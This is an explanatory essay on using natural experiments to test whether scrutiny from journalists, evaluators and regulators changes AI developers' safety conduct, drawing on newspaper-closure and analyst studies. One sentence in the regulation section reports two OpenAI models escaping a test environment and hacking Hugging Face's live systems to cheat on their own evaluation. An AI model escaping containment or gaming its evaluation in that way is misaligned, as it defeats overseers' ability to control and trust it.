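# Does Outside Scrutiny Change How AI Developers Behave? Finding Out from Natural Experiments

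## Why comparing watched and unwatched companies misleads

Outside scrutiny of AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI comes from journalists, regulators, and outside evaluators who test models or review safety claims. These outsiders can report, publicise or penalise what they find. Much AI policy assumes that companies behave more carefully when outsiders are looking, which is plausible but hard to test. Comparing the safety practices of closely watched developers with those of the rest is misleading, because a developer's own behaviour affects how closely it is watched. A better method is to look for occasions when scrutiny rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the developer's behaviour. Economists have used this method to study newspapers, stock-market analysts and government inspections.

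### Who watches, and with what powers

Journalists have no right to see a company's files, and they can penalize it only by publishing what they find. They work from public products, leaked documents and people willing to talk, but they can still learn a lot about a company's internal workings. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report on internal documents, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X's official filings were less informative. Vergnolle found that none of the company's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, assessed Grok.

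Developers decide how much outside evaluators can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system, including the ability to train the model further. Evaluators also typically get days rather than weeks, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

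Evaluators can find faults, but they cannot stop a release, and when their work involves confidential information, the developer has a large say in what the public learns about it. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a developer who expects an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier. The fixes are decent evidence that testing can improve a product, at least at companies that agreed to be tested.

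Regulators can force companies to disclose information and change what they do. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to source code if need be) and order changes, up to withdrawal of the model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding information or access or for breaking the law's other rules. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the office without waiting for a request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), can fine a platform up to £18 million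 or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases it can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw, or to make internet providers block the site.

Powers on this scale do not guarantee much scrutiny. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Days earlier, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on their own evaluation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

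### Attention depends on conduct

Scrutiny usually follows reports of a problem, as it did in the Grok affair. After reports of the images appeared, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain itself. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened another the same week and on 16 January demanded that xAI stop (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The European Commission is also investigating. In late November two Democratic attorneys general were suing several of Elon Musk's companies over the same images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

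In a comparison of AI developers, xAI would combine heavy scrutiny with a bad safety record. A few such companies are enough to make scrutiny look useless or even harmful, although the bad records brought the scrutiny. Even if each of those inquiries had made xAI more careful, more scrutiny would still correlate with worse safety records.

Comparing a company with its own past does not solve the problem. On 15 January, ten days after first contacting X, Ofcom noted that the company said it had put measures in place to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. X may have acted because of Ofcom, but the press reports that had prompted Ofcom or the investigation in California might have been enough, or X might have acted anyway. Outsiders also tend to step in when a company is at its worst, and it is then likely to look better a little later whatever anyone does. The same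 episode can therefore make scrutiny look harmful when we compare one company with another, and effective when we compare a company with its own past.

Voluntary evaluation produces the opposite error. Brundage and colleagues write that participation is "concentrated among a few developers", and evaluators depend on those companies' goodwill for access. A developer with a strong safety team has less to fear from an evaluation and more to gain by publicising it; Anthropic, for example, let the evaluator METR review its own report on sabotage risks. Even if evaluators never changed anything at the companies they evaluated, those companies would still have better safety practices than the others, on average, because careful companies are more likely to invite evaluators.

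Developers' size and reputation further complicate the comparison. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is among the most capable, and it places extra duties on the developer. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers in this class got additional questions when the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Big developers can afford more safety staff but also have more users who might come to harm, so size could bias the comparison in either direction. Christoph notes that companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect more trust from the Commission, while non-signatories, of which Meta is the best known, can expect more requests for information. The law firm Paul Weiss reads the Commission's guidelines as also allowing more model evaluations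 of non-signatories. A cautious company may therefore get more scrutiny from evaluators and less from the regulator. If the data combine these two kinds of scrutiny, it is unclear which bias is larger.

Statistical controls help only with what a researcher can measure easily, such as a company's size. It is hard to measure how much a company's leaders care about safety, which is likely to affect both its conduct and its dealings with outsiders.

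A study from finance shows how large the error can be. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) examined the earnings forecasts of brokerage analysts, which tend to be too optimistic, partly because the companies they cover like good reports. Rival analysts covering the same stock might keep them honest. The study measures the honesty of the watchers, not the conduct of the companies, but the same statistical problem arises, because analysts choose which stocks to cover and tend to avoid those about which they have nothing good to say. An ordinary regression with the usual controls found that when a stock had one analyst fewer, optimism was higher by at most 2 basis points, or 0.02% of the share price, and some versions found no effect. Hong and Kacperczyk then looked at stocks that had lost an analyst because two brokerage houses merged. On a conservative estimate, optimism rose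 by 15 basis points, more than seven times as much.

### Natural experiments and a worked example

The mergers were a natural experiment, meaning a real event that changes conditions for some units and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. When two brokerage houses that each employ an oil analyst merge, the new firm usually lets one go. Hong and Kacperczyk found fifteen such mergers between 1980 and 2005, affecting 948 stocks. For AI developers, the useful event would be a coverage shock, a sudden rise or fall in how closely a company is watched that its own conduct did not cause.

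Researchers usually analyse such an event with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a news outlet assigns reporters to some AI developers but not others, then closes because its owner has lost a fortune in property. The companies it covered are the treated companies, and the others are the comparison companies. The outcome is the average number of days a developer spends on safety testing before releasing a model. All the numbers here are invented.

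| | Year before closure | Year after closure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated companies | 20 days | 14 days | −6 |
| Comparison companies | 24 days | 22 days | −2 |

The estimate is the change among treated companies minus the change among comparison companies:

(14 − 20) − (22 − 24) = −6 − (−2) = −4

On these figures, losing coverage reduced testing by four days per model. Simpler comparisons overstate the effect. In the year after the closure, the treated companies tested for eight days less than the others, but four days of that gap existed before the closure. The treated companies also tested for six days less than they had a year earlier, but the other companies cut two days as well, perhaps because competition was shortening everyone's schedules. Difference-in-differences removes both the earlier gap and the shared decline.

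This works only under an assumption called parallel trends, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the closure. The treated companies would then have gone from 20 days to 18, losing two days as the comparison companies did. Nobody can observe that 18, because the closure happened. If the treated companies faced stronger competition and would have dropped to 16 anyway, the closure caused a loss of only two days, and the estimate of four is double the true effect. The groups can start at different levels, because the method compares changes, but it matters whether the changes are assumed to be equal in days or in percentages. The comparison companies' two lost days were about 8% of their testing time. The same percentage cut would have taken the treated companies to about 18.3 days, which raises the estimate to about 4.3.

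The standard check is to compare the two groups over earlier years. If their testing times rose and fell together for several years before the closure, the assumption is more plausible, though the groups could still have diverged for another reason in the year the outlet shut. Hong and Kacperczyk checked that the affected stocks had not already been diverging from the others before the mergers. They also chose comparison stocks that were similar in market value, past returns, number of analysts and other characteristics. Close matches are harder to find among AI developers, because there are few of them and they react to one another.

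### What makes a shock usable

A shock can support this kind of estimate if it changed scrutiny, if the companies' conduct did not cause it, and if it affected conduct only through scrutiny. A researcher can use data to settle whether scrutiny changed, but has to argue for the other two conditions from the history of the event and then look for evidence that the argument is wrong.

A study needs to check that scrutiny actually changed. An analyst who loses a job in a merger may join another firm and keep covering the same stock, which leaves coverage unchanged. It is also possible that both analysts leave and the stock loses two. Hong and Kacperczyk found an average loss of about one analyst per stock, an estimate 5.7 times its standard error and so very unlikely to be due to chance. In the invented example, a rival paper might hire the reporters within a month. New legal powers need the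 same check. The AI Office could compel answers from 2 August 2026, but it sent its first formal requests three weeks later. A study that dated the change from the law alone would assume that developers felt it at once.

Ofcom's investigation of X plainly fails the condition on conduct, since the images caused it. The brokerage mergers meet it fairly comfortably, because an analyst's departure through redundancy or a clash of cultures has no obvious connection with the optimism of analysts at other brokerages. Many cases fall in between. If the invented outlet had closed because AI developers pulled their advertising after critical stories, the companies would have partly caused the closure, and those that pulled the most advertising might also have the most to hide.

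Economists call the last condition the exclusion restriction. The mergers would have violated it if a merged house tended to keep the more optimistic of its two analysts, because average optimism would then have risen even if competition had no effect. Hong and Kacperczyk therefore looked separately at analysts who covered the same stocks for other houses, and found the same rise. They also checked that the mergers had changed the forecasts and not the earnings.

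New laws often break the condition because duties and enforcement tend to arrive close together. Ofcom credits its enforcement with new age checks on pornography sites, but the legal duties it was enforcing were less than a year old, and some sites may just have been obeying the law. Similarly, 高 reports that EU rules on labelling AI-generated content began to apply on the day the AI Office's powers took effect, so a developer that changed its products that August may have been complying with those rules rather than responding to the Office's scrutiny.

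## Deciding which effect to estimate

A shock that meets these conditions lets a researcher estimate how a change in scrutiny affected an outcome, but the researcher still has to choose which outcome to study. The choice matters because outsiders can influence a developer in several ways, not all of them good for safety. If a newspaper closed and testing times stayed the same, it may have had no influence, or it may have made developers more careful in some ways and more hurried in others.

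### Four ways scrutiny could work

The most familiar mechanism is deterrence, in which a company takes more care because it fears exposure. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which people make if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources another way. A higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment should therefore reduce offending. Becker notes that nearly all theories of crime agree on the direction of this effect, though not on its size, and that people with experience of the courts tend to think the chance of conviction matters more than the punishment. For an AI developer, the offence might be skipping a test, and the punishment might be a fine or a damaging news story. Because deterrence needs only a threat, it can start before any scrutiny takes place.

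Correction means that outsiders find a fault the company missed. This can help even a company that is already doing its best. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) describes a case from May 2024, when Google's AI search answers suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The answer went viral and Google adjusted the feature. Google may also have feared more ridicule, so the case could include some deterrence. Correction alone starts only when outsiders report a fault, and it need not extend beyond that fault.

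Watchers can also push developers towards other goals. If journalists and investors reward fast releases or high benchmark scores, a developer that wants their approval may cut its testing. This kind of pressure may be one reason why studies of companies that lost stock-market analysts have reached opposite conclusions about whether analysts improve conduct.

The remaining mechanism is display, in which the company improves only what outsiders see. Some industrial plants, for example, pollute less on days when regulators measure the air. Similarly, a developer might publish a longer system card (the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards) without doing any more testing.

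| | Documents | Practice | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fewer misleading claims, sometimes fewer claims of any kind | More care wherever outsiders might find a fault | Fewer |
| Correction | Accounts of particular faults and repairs | Repairs to what outsiders reported, little change elsewhere | Fewer of the kind reported |
| Pressure towards other goals | More about speed and scores | Less time and money for safety | More, perhaps after a delay |
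| Display | Longer and more polished | Better only where outsiders can see | About the same, or more if hidden work suffers |

The last column refers to all incidents, recorded or not. More reporters will find more incidents even if a company has changed nothing. This detection effect can hide the conduct effect, which is the change in the company's behavior caused by outside scrutiny.

Documents are easy to collect but provide little evidence about the mechanism, since both deterrence and display can improve them. Pressure can also lead companies to disclose less. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, model a company with two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The manager may learn the results early and can publish all, some or none of them. An activist looks harder at companies that publish only good news and penalises those found to have hidden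 bad news. Stronger pressure reduces this selective reporting, but it also leads companies with good expected performance to stop publishing, while those with poor expected performance publish more. A plausible reason is that a company with a good reputation gains little by announcing a success that everyone expected. The model covers only the choice of what to disclose, so the activist cannot affect environmental performance in it.

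Data on real companies fit part of this picture. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied environmental reporting at 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. Companies that did more environmental damage reported less selectively, particularly in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny and to international norms. Those companies did not come under scrutiny by chance, so the study has the weaknesses of any comparison between watched and unwatched companies. It also measured how honestly companies reported, and a company can report heavy pollution honestly without reducing it.

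### A model of safety effort

A small model shows when more watching should lead to more safety work. All the numbers are invented. A developer is about to release a model with one serious fault, and *e* is the chance that its own safety work catches the fault first. Greater certainty gets steadily more expensive, so the work costs 5*e*² million dollars. If the fault survives, outsiders expose it with probability *w*, and exposure costs the company $30 million in fines and lost business. The company chooses *e* to minimise

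5*e*² + 30*w*(1 − *e*)

The first term is the cost of safety work and the second is the chance of exposure times the loss. The total is lowest when a little more effort costs as much as it saves, which happens when 10*e* = 30*w*, or *e* = 3*w*. If outsiders have a 10% chance of exposing a fault the company misses, the company does enough work to catch the fault 30% of the time. If their chance doubles to 20%, the company catches it 60% of the time. Doubling the loss instead would have the same effect. More watching has no effect if exposure costs the company nothing, or once *w* reaches a third, because the company then already catches the fault every time.

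The model also shows why counting scandals can mislead. A scandal happens only if the fault survives and outsiders find it. When *w* rises from 10% to 20%, the chance of a scandal rises from 7% to 8%, even though the chance that the fault survives falls from 70% to 40%.

In some models, compliance is a yes-or-no decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule that a company complies if compliance costs less than the chance of detection times the penalty and other losses. Under this rule, a modest increase in scrutiny changes only companies that were already close to complying. The chance of detection can be low even with regular audits. In the book's example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. One audit then has a 32% chance of catching a given deficiency (0.4 × 0.8), and three annual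 audits have a 68.6% chance.

So far, outsiders could see everything that mattered. Suppose there is a second fault that they cannot see, and that it costs the company $4.5 million on average if it survives, because some customers run into trouble and leave. Let *v* be the chance of catching the visible fault and *h* the chance of catching the hidden one. The two kinds of work compete for the same engineers and computers, which adds 5*vh* to the cost. The company now minimises

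5*v*² + 5*h*² + 5*vh* + 30*w*(1 − *v*) + 4.5(1 − *h*)

| | *w* = 10% | *w* = 20%, company can expand its safety work | *w* = 20%, total effort fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the visible fault | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of catching the hidden fault | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Average number of faults caught | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the company can expand its safety work, more watching raises total effort but also shifts some effort from hidden work to visible work. This lowers expected harm only if the hidden fault is less than twice as harmful as the visible one. At exactly twice, expected harm is unchanged, and above that it rises. If total effort is fixed, as it might be for some months before new staff arrive, more watching only shifts effort to the visible part.

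The idea of competing tasks comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would draw effort away from creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it. In some cases a fixed wage is best. They also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. In the model above, fully separate safety teams would remove the 5*vh* term. The company would then catch the hidden fault 45% of the time, however closely outsiders watched the visible part.

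A company may also fake visible safety work. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who can either earn a credential honestly or cheat on one of the measures behind it. They stop cheating on a measure once the chance of detection times the loss from being caught reaches a threshold for that measure. If the chance of detection depends only on whether they cheat, audits affect that choice but not how much they cheat.

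The company's own stake in hidden safety, $4.5 million here, may be too small. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and the developer may invest too little in safety because it receives only part of what they gain from a safer model. A legal minimum raises investment, but a strict one also lowers profits and could drive the developer out of the market. A study of only surviving companies would miss such an exit. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic answers and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

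### A game in which the press replaces the regulator

The effort model assumed the $30 million loss. In the game that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues studied, the loss comes from customers who read the news. The players are creators, who make safe or unsafe AI products, and users, who can adopt every product, adopt none or follow the advice of one of two news outlets. The good outlet investigates creators and judges them correctly with probability *q*, but following it costs the user something. The bad outlet is free and no more accurate than a coin toss. The outlets never change their behaviour.

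A creator earns *b* when a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs *c*. Only followers of the good outlet treat safe and unsafe products differently. If they make up a share *x* of users, the payoffs in the game imply that safety is worth its cost when

*x*(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*

If an outlet is right 90% of the time, the benefit is 0.4 and the safety cost is 0.1, safety is worthwhile only when more than 31% of users follow the outlet. Doubling the safety cost raises that threshold to 62.5%. If the outlet is right only half the time, the left side is zero and safety is never worthwhile.

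In each population, strategies that earn more than average become more common. Starting from an equal mix of strategies, safe development spread if the good outlet was accurate enough and neither the outlet nor safety cost too much. With other values at their usual levels, safe development no longer spread when safety cost more than about 0.25 or the outlet cost more than about 0.35, compared with the 0.4 a user gains from a safe product. When either cost was higher, the outlet had to be more accurate.

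Even then, safety rose and fell in cycles. When most products are safe, users stop paying for the good outlet and adopt everything. Unsafe creators then do well until users return to the outlet. The game can also collapse, with creators making only unsafe products and users adopting none of them. With one set of values, a population that began with 50% safe creators went into cycles, while one that began with 45% collapsed. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 starting points, and 38.6% ended in collapse. Populations often recovered in a version with 150 individual players who occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

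The game leaves out media bias, and each user follows at most one outlet. It also counts only harm to a product's own users. Many harms that worry AI policymakers fall on people who never chose the product, and customers have less reason to punish a developer for those harms.

An earlier game by many of the same researchers suggests that it matters whom journalists investigate. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) includes regulators, who may or may not do their job, and commentators, who may or may not investigate properly. If commentators investigate developers, users who follow them refuse unsafe products, and an unsafe developer earns nothing. If commentators investigate regulators instead, those users adopt products whenever the regulator is effective, so an unsafe developer makes the sale but pays a penalty. If the regulator is lax, those users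 stay away, which can hurt a careful developer that has already paid for safety.

### A simulation with one news outlet

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a simulation with many more participants. It has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, 51 groups of consumers and one news outlet, and it runs for 40 simulated months. Language models make decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules do in others. The news outlet always follows fixed rules. It reports every critical incident, and other events, including milder incidents and large gains in benchmark scores, compete for six slots a month.

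Coverage mainly affects whether consumers look for alternatives. In a normal month, 5% of a developer's users in each group look. Negative coverage raises this rate by the product of the attention the developer gets (from 0 to 1), the strength of the negative tone (from 0 to 1), and the group's trust in public leaderboards. With attention at 0.8, tone at 0.5 and trust at 0.5, the rate rises from 5% to 25%. Coverage does not change how satisfied users are with a product. Venture capital and corporate funders also factor the tone of coverage into their scores for developers.

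In the runs with fixed rules, crisis coverage makes every developer move four percentage points of its budget from research to safety, and a developer that has a critical incident of its own moves twelve. These runs cannot show that coverage increases safety spending, because that effect is built into the rules.

The simulated outlet reacts to public events and never uncovers a hidden fault, so it cannot correct anything. Dave and colleagues also leave out social media, differences between trade and mainstream outlets, the incentive to run stories that attract clicks, and whistleblowers. Their published experiments concern whether benchmarks should keep their questions secret. They outline, but did not run, a test in which the outlet would shift its attention from leaderboards to incidents, or the other way round, to see whether developers shifted their spending to match. That test would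 bear directly on pressure towards other goals.

The game and the simulation are both models, so neither is evidence about how real companies respond to coverage. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues do mention some real cases. For example, after the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising it, the company removed those terms. Given the timing, the report probably contributed to that change, but the case provides little evidence about whether coverage makes models safer.

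### What to write down first

An analyst should define the effect before looking at the results, because afterwards it is tempting to try several outcomes and report only the one that changed.

The definition of the effect has to specify who is doing the scrutinizing, because an estimate for journalists may not apply to evaluators or regulators, who have different powers. It should also specify whether scrutiny rose or fell, because losing scrutiny may not undo the effects of gaining it. A developer that fixed a fault after an evaluator's report has no reason to bring it back when the evaluator leaves, whereas deterrence should fade as the threat does. In the media game, a population that has collapsed may stay unsafe even if the good outlet is still available.

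Researchers choosing which practice to measure should consider what outsiders can see. In the two-fault example, a researcher who measured only visible work would find a large improvement and miss the drop in hidden work. It is better to measure both a visible practice and a hidden one, if the data allow it.

The right period to study depends on the mechanism. Correction follows a report, but deterrence can begin earlier, when a company expects scrutiny. This effect, which economists call anticipation, is a particular concern with new legal powers because companies often know the start date well in advance. A study that covers only a few months may capture a company moving staff to visible work before it has had time to hire more. Even several years may be too short to study rare and severe incidents.

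Finally, the analyst has to say what the comparison is. Losing one newspaper among several is a much smaller change than losing all press coverage. The comparison companies may also respond to what happens to the treated ones, which is called spillover. Their conduct then no longer shows what would have happened without the shock. For the invented newspaper closure, the analyst could define the effect as that of losing one specialist paper on the days of safety testing per model at the developers it had covered. The comparison would be between what those developers did in the year after the paper closed and what they would have done that year had it stayed open.

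## Using losses of press coverage

Local newspapers in the United States have been closing for two decades, so researchers have real cases much like the invented closure above. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) asked whether companies broke more rules after a local daily closed. The answer was not obvious in advance, because local papers have few reporters and get about 60% of their revenue from advertising, and earlier research had found that they tended to flatter their advertisers.

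### What happened after 33 closures

Heese and colleagues found 33 closures of daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, in 45 counties according to their map and 49 according to their text. They left out mergers and newspapers that went weekly or online-only, because those changes don't necessarily reduce local news. The treated units are 1,357 factories, shops, mines and other facilities in the affected counties, all owned by listed companies.

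The violation records come from Violation Tracker, a database of cases in which US federal agencies imposed a penalty of at least $5,000. The final sample has 26,450 violations at 10,647 facilities from 2000 to 2017. More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety, but these accounted for less than 1% of the penalty money. Almost half of the money came from 146 cases, in which companies had defrauded the government or promoted medical products for unapproved uses.

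For example, the Rocky Mountain News in Denver closed in 2009, so the treated period for a Denver facility is 2009 to 2011, and the period before is 2006 to 2008. The estimate is a difference-in-differences that compares facilities in counties that lost a paper with facilities in the same state whose counties lost none. It adjusts for the facility's size, its parent company's finances, and the county's labor force and unemployment rate.

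Heese and colleagues report that newspaper closures raised violations by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. Both estimates are statistically significant but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for penalties runs from about 2% to 28%.

### Why 1.1% and 15.2% may describe the same change

The gap between the two figures could come almost entirely from their units. They may not mean that companies committed slightly more violations and paid much larger penalties for them, though Heese and colleagues infer that violations after a closure carried higher penalties on average.

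In any given year, at least 90% of the facilities had no violation. Researchers usually estimate percentage effects by analysing the logarithm of the outcome, but zero has no logarithm. Heese and colleagues therefore analysed log(1 + *y*), where *y* is either the number of violations or the penalties in dollars. When a facility goes from no violations to one, log(1 + *y*) rises from 0 to 0.69 for the count. If the facility pays the median penalty of $15,375, log(1 + *y*) for dollars rises from 0 to 9.64, which is 14 times as much and matches the ratio between the two headline estimates.

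Suppose that after a closure 1.58 more facilities in every hundred have a violation each year, each with the median penalty. This single change reproduces both headline figures, and it gives other "percentages" if the penalties are in other units:

| Outcome | log(1 + *y*) for one typical violation | Apparent effect of a closure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of violations | 0.69 | 1.1% |
| Penalties in thousands of dollars | 2.80 | 4.4% |
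| Penalties in dollars | 9.64 | 15.2% |
| Penalties in cents | 14.25 | 22.5% |

A true percentage change would be the same in dollars as in cents. Chen and Roth (2022) prove in *Logs with zeros?* that whenever a treatment changes how often the outcome is zero, a researcher can get an effect of any size from log(1 + *y*) by changing the units. A change from zero to a positive number can't be expressed as a percentage, so the units determine how much it counts.

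Heese and colleagues provide a better guide to the size of the effect in a check that pairs treated facilities with similar ones in the same state and industry. After the closures, the treated facilities' average was 14% higher than their partners' for the log of the violation count and 16% higher for the log of penalties. The two figures nearly agree because expressing each difference as a percentage of the partners' average removes most of the influence of the units. Recorded violations therefore became about 15% more common. The main regression implies a larger rise, since it finds 1.58 extra facilities per hundred with a violation, and only five to ten per hundred have one in a given year.

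In absolute terms, the effect is small. The average closure affected 41 facilities, so 1.58 per hundred comes to about two extra violations per closure over three years. At the median penalty, those violations would cost about $30,000 in total. Heese and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1.2 million per closure, but they applied the 15.2% to the average penalty, which is dominated by a few enormous cases, the largest of them $2.6 billion.

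The choice of method can change the direction of a result. In *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) reanalysed data from six published finance papers on patents or toxic emissions. They compared log(1 + *y*) regression with Poisson regression, which allows zeros and gives true percentage effects. For three of the six papers, the two methods gave estimates with opposite signs. Heese and colleagues write that their results hold under Poisson regression, but they do not report the estimates.

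### Did the local economy cause both?

Newspapers tend to close where the local economy is weakening, and struggling factories there may cut corners on safety. In that case violations would have risen even if the paper had survived, and the parallel trends assumption would fail. A third of the 33 papers closed in 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis. Comparing facilities within a state removes the effect of a statewide recession, but not that of a slump in one county.

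The most persuasive of Heese and colleagues' several replies compares companies within the affected counties. Newspapers write mostly about prominent companies, so a closure should affect those companies most, whereas a slump should affect all companies. The estimate for log penalties was 0.18 at companies with above-median local coverage and 0.02 at the others. A comparison of large and small companies showed a similar pattern. These differences are only borderline significant, though, and a slump could also hit large companies harder than small ones.

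The effect was also concentrated in counties with only one local newspaper (or at most three, according to the study's appendix). The estimate for log penalties was 0.46 in those counties and 0.10 elsewhere. One would expect this if the surviving newspapers elsewhere took over some of the scrutiny. However, counties with few newspapers are probably smaller and may depend on fewer employers, which would make a slump there worse.

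Another test uses Craigslist, the classified advertising website, which took revenue from newspapers as it spread from city to city. Its arrival may have closed some papers for reasons unrelated to the honesty of local companies. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument. They divide the change in violations after Craigslist's arrival by the change in newspaper closures.

The Craigslist test adds almost nothing to the case because Craigslist is a weak instrument. It raised the chance of a closure by only 0.46 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.25. The usual test of an instrument's strength gives about 3.4, below the common threshold of 10. Estimating the effect of a closure also requires dividing by that 0.0046 increase, which magnifies any error more than 200 times. The resulting effect on log penalties is 27.7, which would mean that a closure multiplies penalties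 by about a trillion.

Heese and colleagues also assigned the closures to random years a thousand times. If companies in the affected counties had been getting worse throughout the period, the false dates should have produced similar effects. Instead, the estimates for log penalties averaged −0.11 with the false dates, compared with 0.15 with the real ones. This suggests the result depends on the actual dates, though an average nearer zero would have been more reassuring. The test also cannot rule out that a slump in the same year as the closure explains the result.

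Before the closures, trends at treated and comparison facilities did not differ significantly. But the estimate for penalties two years before a closure had a standard error about two-thirds the size of the main effect, so a worrying trend could have gone undetected. Together, the checks make local decline less likely to explain the whole effect, but it could still explain part of it.

### Violations that nobody records

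When a newspaper closes, regulators also lose a source of leads. In 2003 the Rocky Mountain News broke the story of fraud at Qwest, a telecoms company based in Denver, and the Securities and Exchange Commission took action against the company a year later. If regulators hear of fewer problems after a closure, recorded violations will rise by less than actual misconduct, and could fall while misconduct rises. Heese and colleagues therefore say their estimates are probably a lower bound.

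They offer two pieces of evidence on this point. The first is that the number of federal workplace safety inspections did not change significantly after newspapers closed, so the rise in violations probably does not come from regulators stepping in to replace the newspaper. The inspection count doesn't cover other agencies or measure how well inspectors knew where to look. The second is toxic emissions, which facilities have to report to the government themselves, so the figures depend less on what inspectors find. Emissions rose by about 18% at the 862 facilities with data, although the estimate is only borderline significant and companies could have misreported their emissions.

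The lost leads make it more likely that the true effect is larger than the estimate, but a local slump could bias the estimate upward. Heese and colleagues also suggest that companies may have shifted misconduct from one facility to another in response to newspaper closures. For example, a company might move its riskiest work to a town that has just lost its paper. This spillover would reduce violations at some of the comparison facilities, so the estimate would exaggerate the rise in total misconduct.

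### Financial advisers

*When Spotlights Fade* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) applied the same idea to individuals, using the records of 946,717 American financial advisers and 247 closures in 205 counties between 2011 and 2017. Its measure of misconduct included settling a customer's complaint, losing a job after allegations, and criminal or regulatory sanctions. Li and colleagues compared each adviser's record before and after a closure with the records of advisers in unaffected counties, and adjusted for anything that affected a whole brokerage firm in a given year.

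In an average year, 0.721% of advisers had at least one case of misconduct. After a closure, that share rose by 19%, or 0.139 percentage points, which is about 14 more advisers in every 10,000.

The size of the effect depends on the method. When closures happen in different years, an ordinary regression can compare counties that lose a paper with counties that lost one earlier, which may distort the result. Li and colleagues kept affected counties out of the comparison group and also tried two newer methods. One, a stacked design, builds a separate dataset for each year's closures, with comparison counties that had none, then pools the datasets. It gave an increase of 0.074 points, about half the original estimate. When they also restricted the comparison to economically similar counties within 75 miles, the increase was 0.057 points, or 7.7%. The other method gave larger effects than the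 original, between 0.17 and 0.24 points.

The 7.7% figure is the most relevant to the worry about local decline, because nearby counties with similar economies probably share many of the same troubles. Most of the drop from 19% to 7.7% came from switching to the stacked design, and only a little came from the closer matching, so regional decline seems to explain only a small part of the effect. Problems confined to the county that lost its paper could still explain some of the remaining effect.

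Li and colleagues also considered whether closures might have improved detection. Brokerage firms, for instance, may have used their influence over the local paper to distract investors from their advisers' misconduct. If so, the increase should have been concentrated in customers' complaints and in counties far from the industry regulator's offices. But cases brought by firms and regulators rose at least as much as customers' complaints, and the increase was about the same near the regulator's offices as far from them. These tests do not address the opposite problem, that leads were lost when papers closed, which would again make the recorded increase too small.

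The study also has some direct evidence of deterrence. Advisers with a recorded case of misconduct were 25 percentage points more likely than others to leave their employer by the next year. After a newspaper closure, this gap shrank by about a quarter. With no local paper to publicise a case, a firm may find it easier to keep the adviser, which would give advisers less reason to avoid misconduct.

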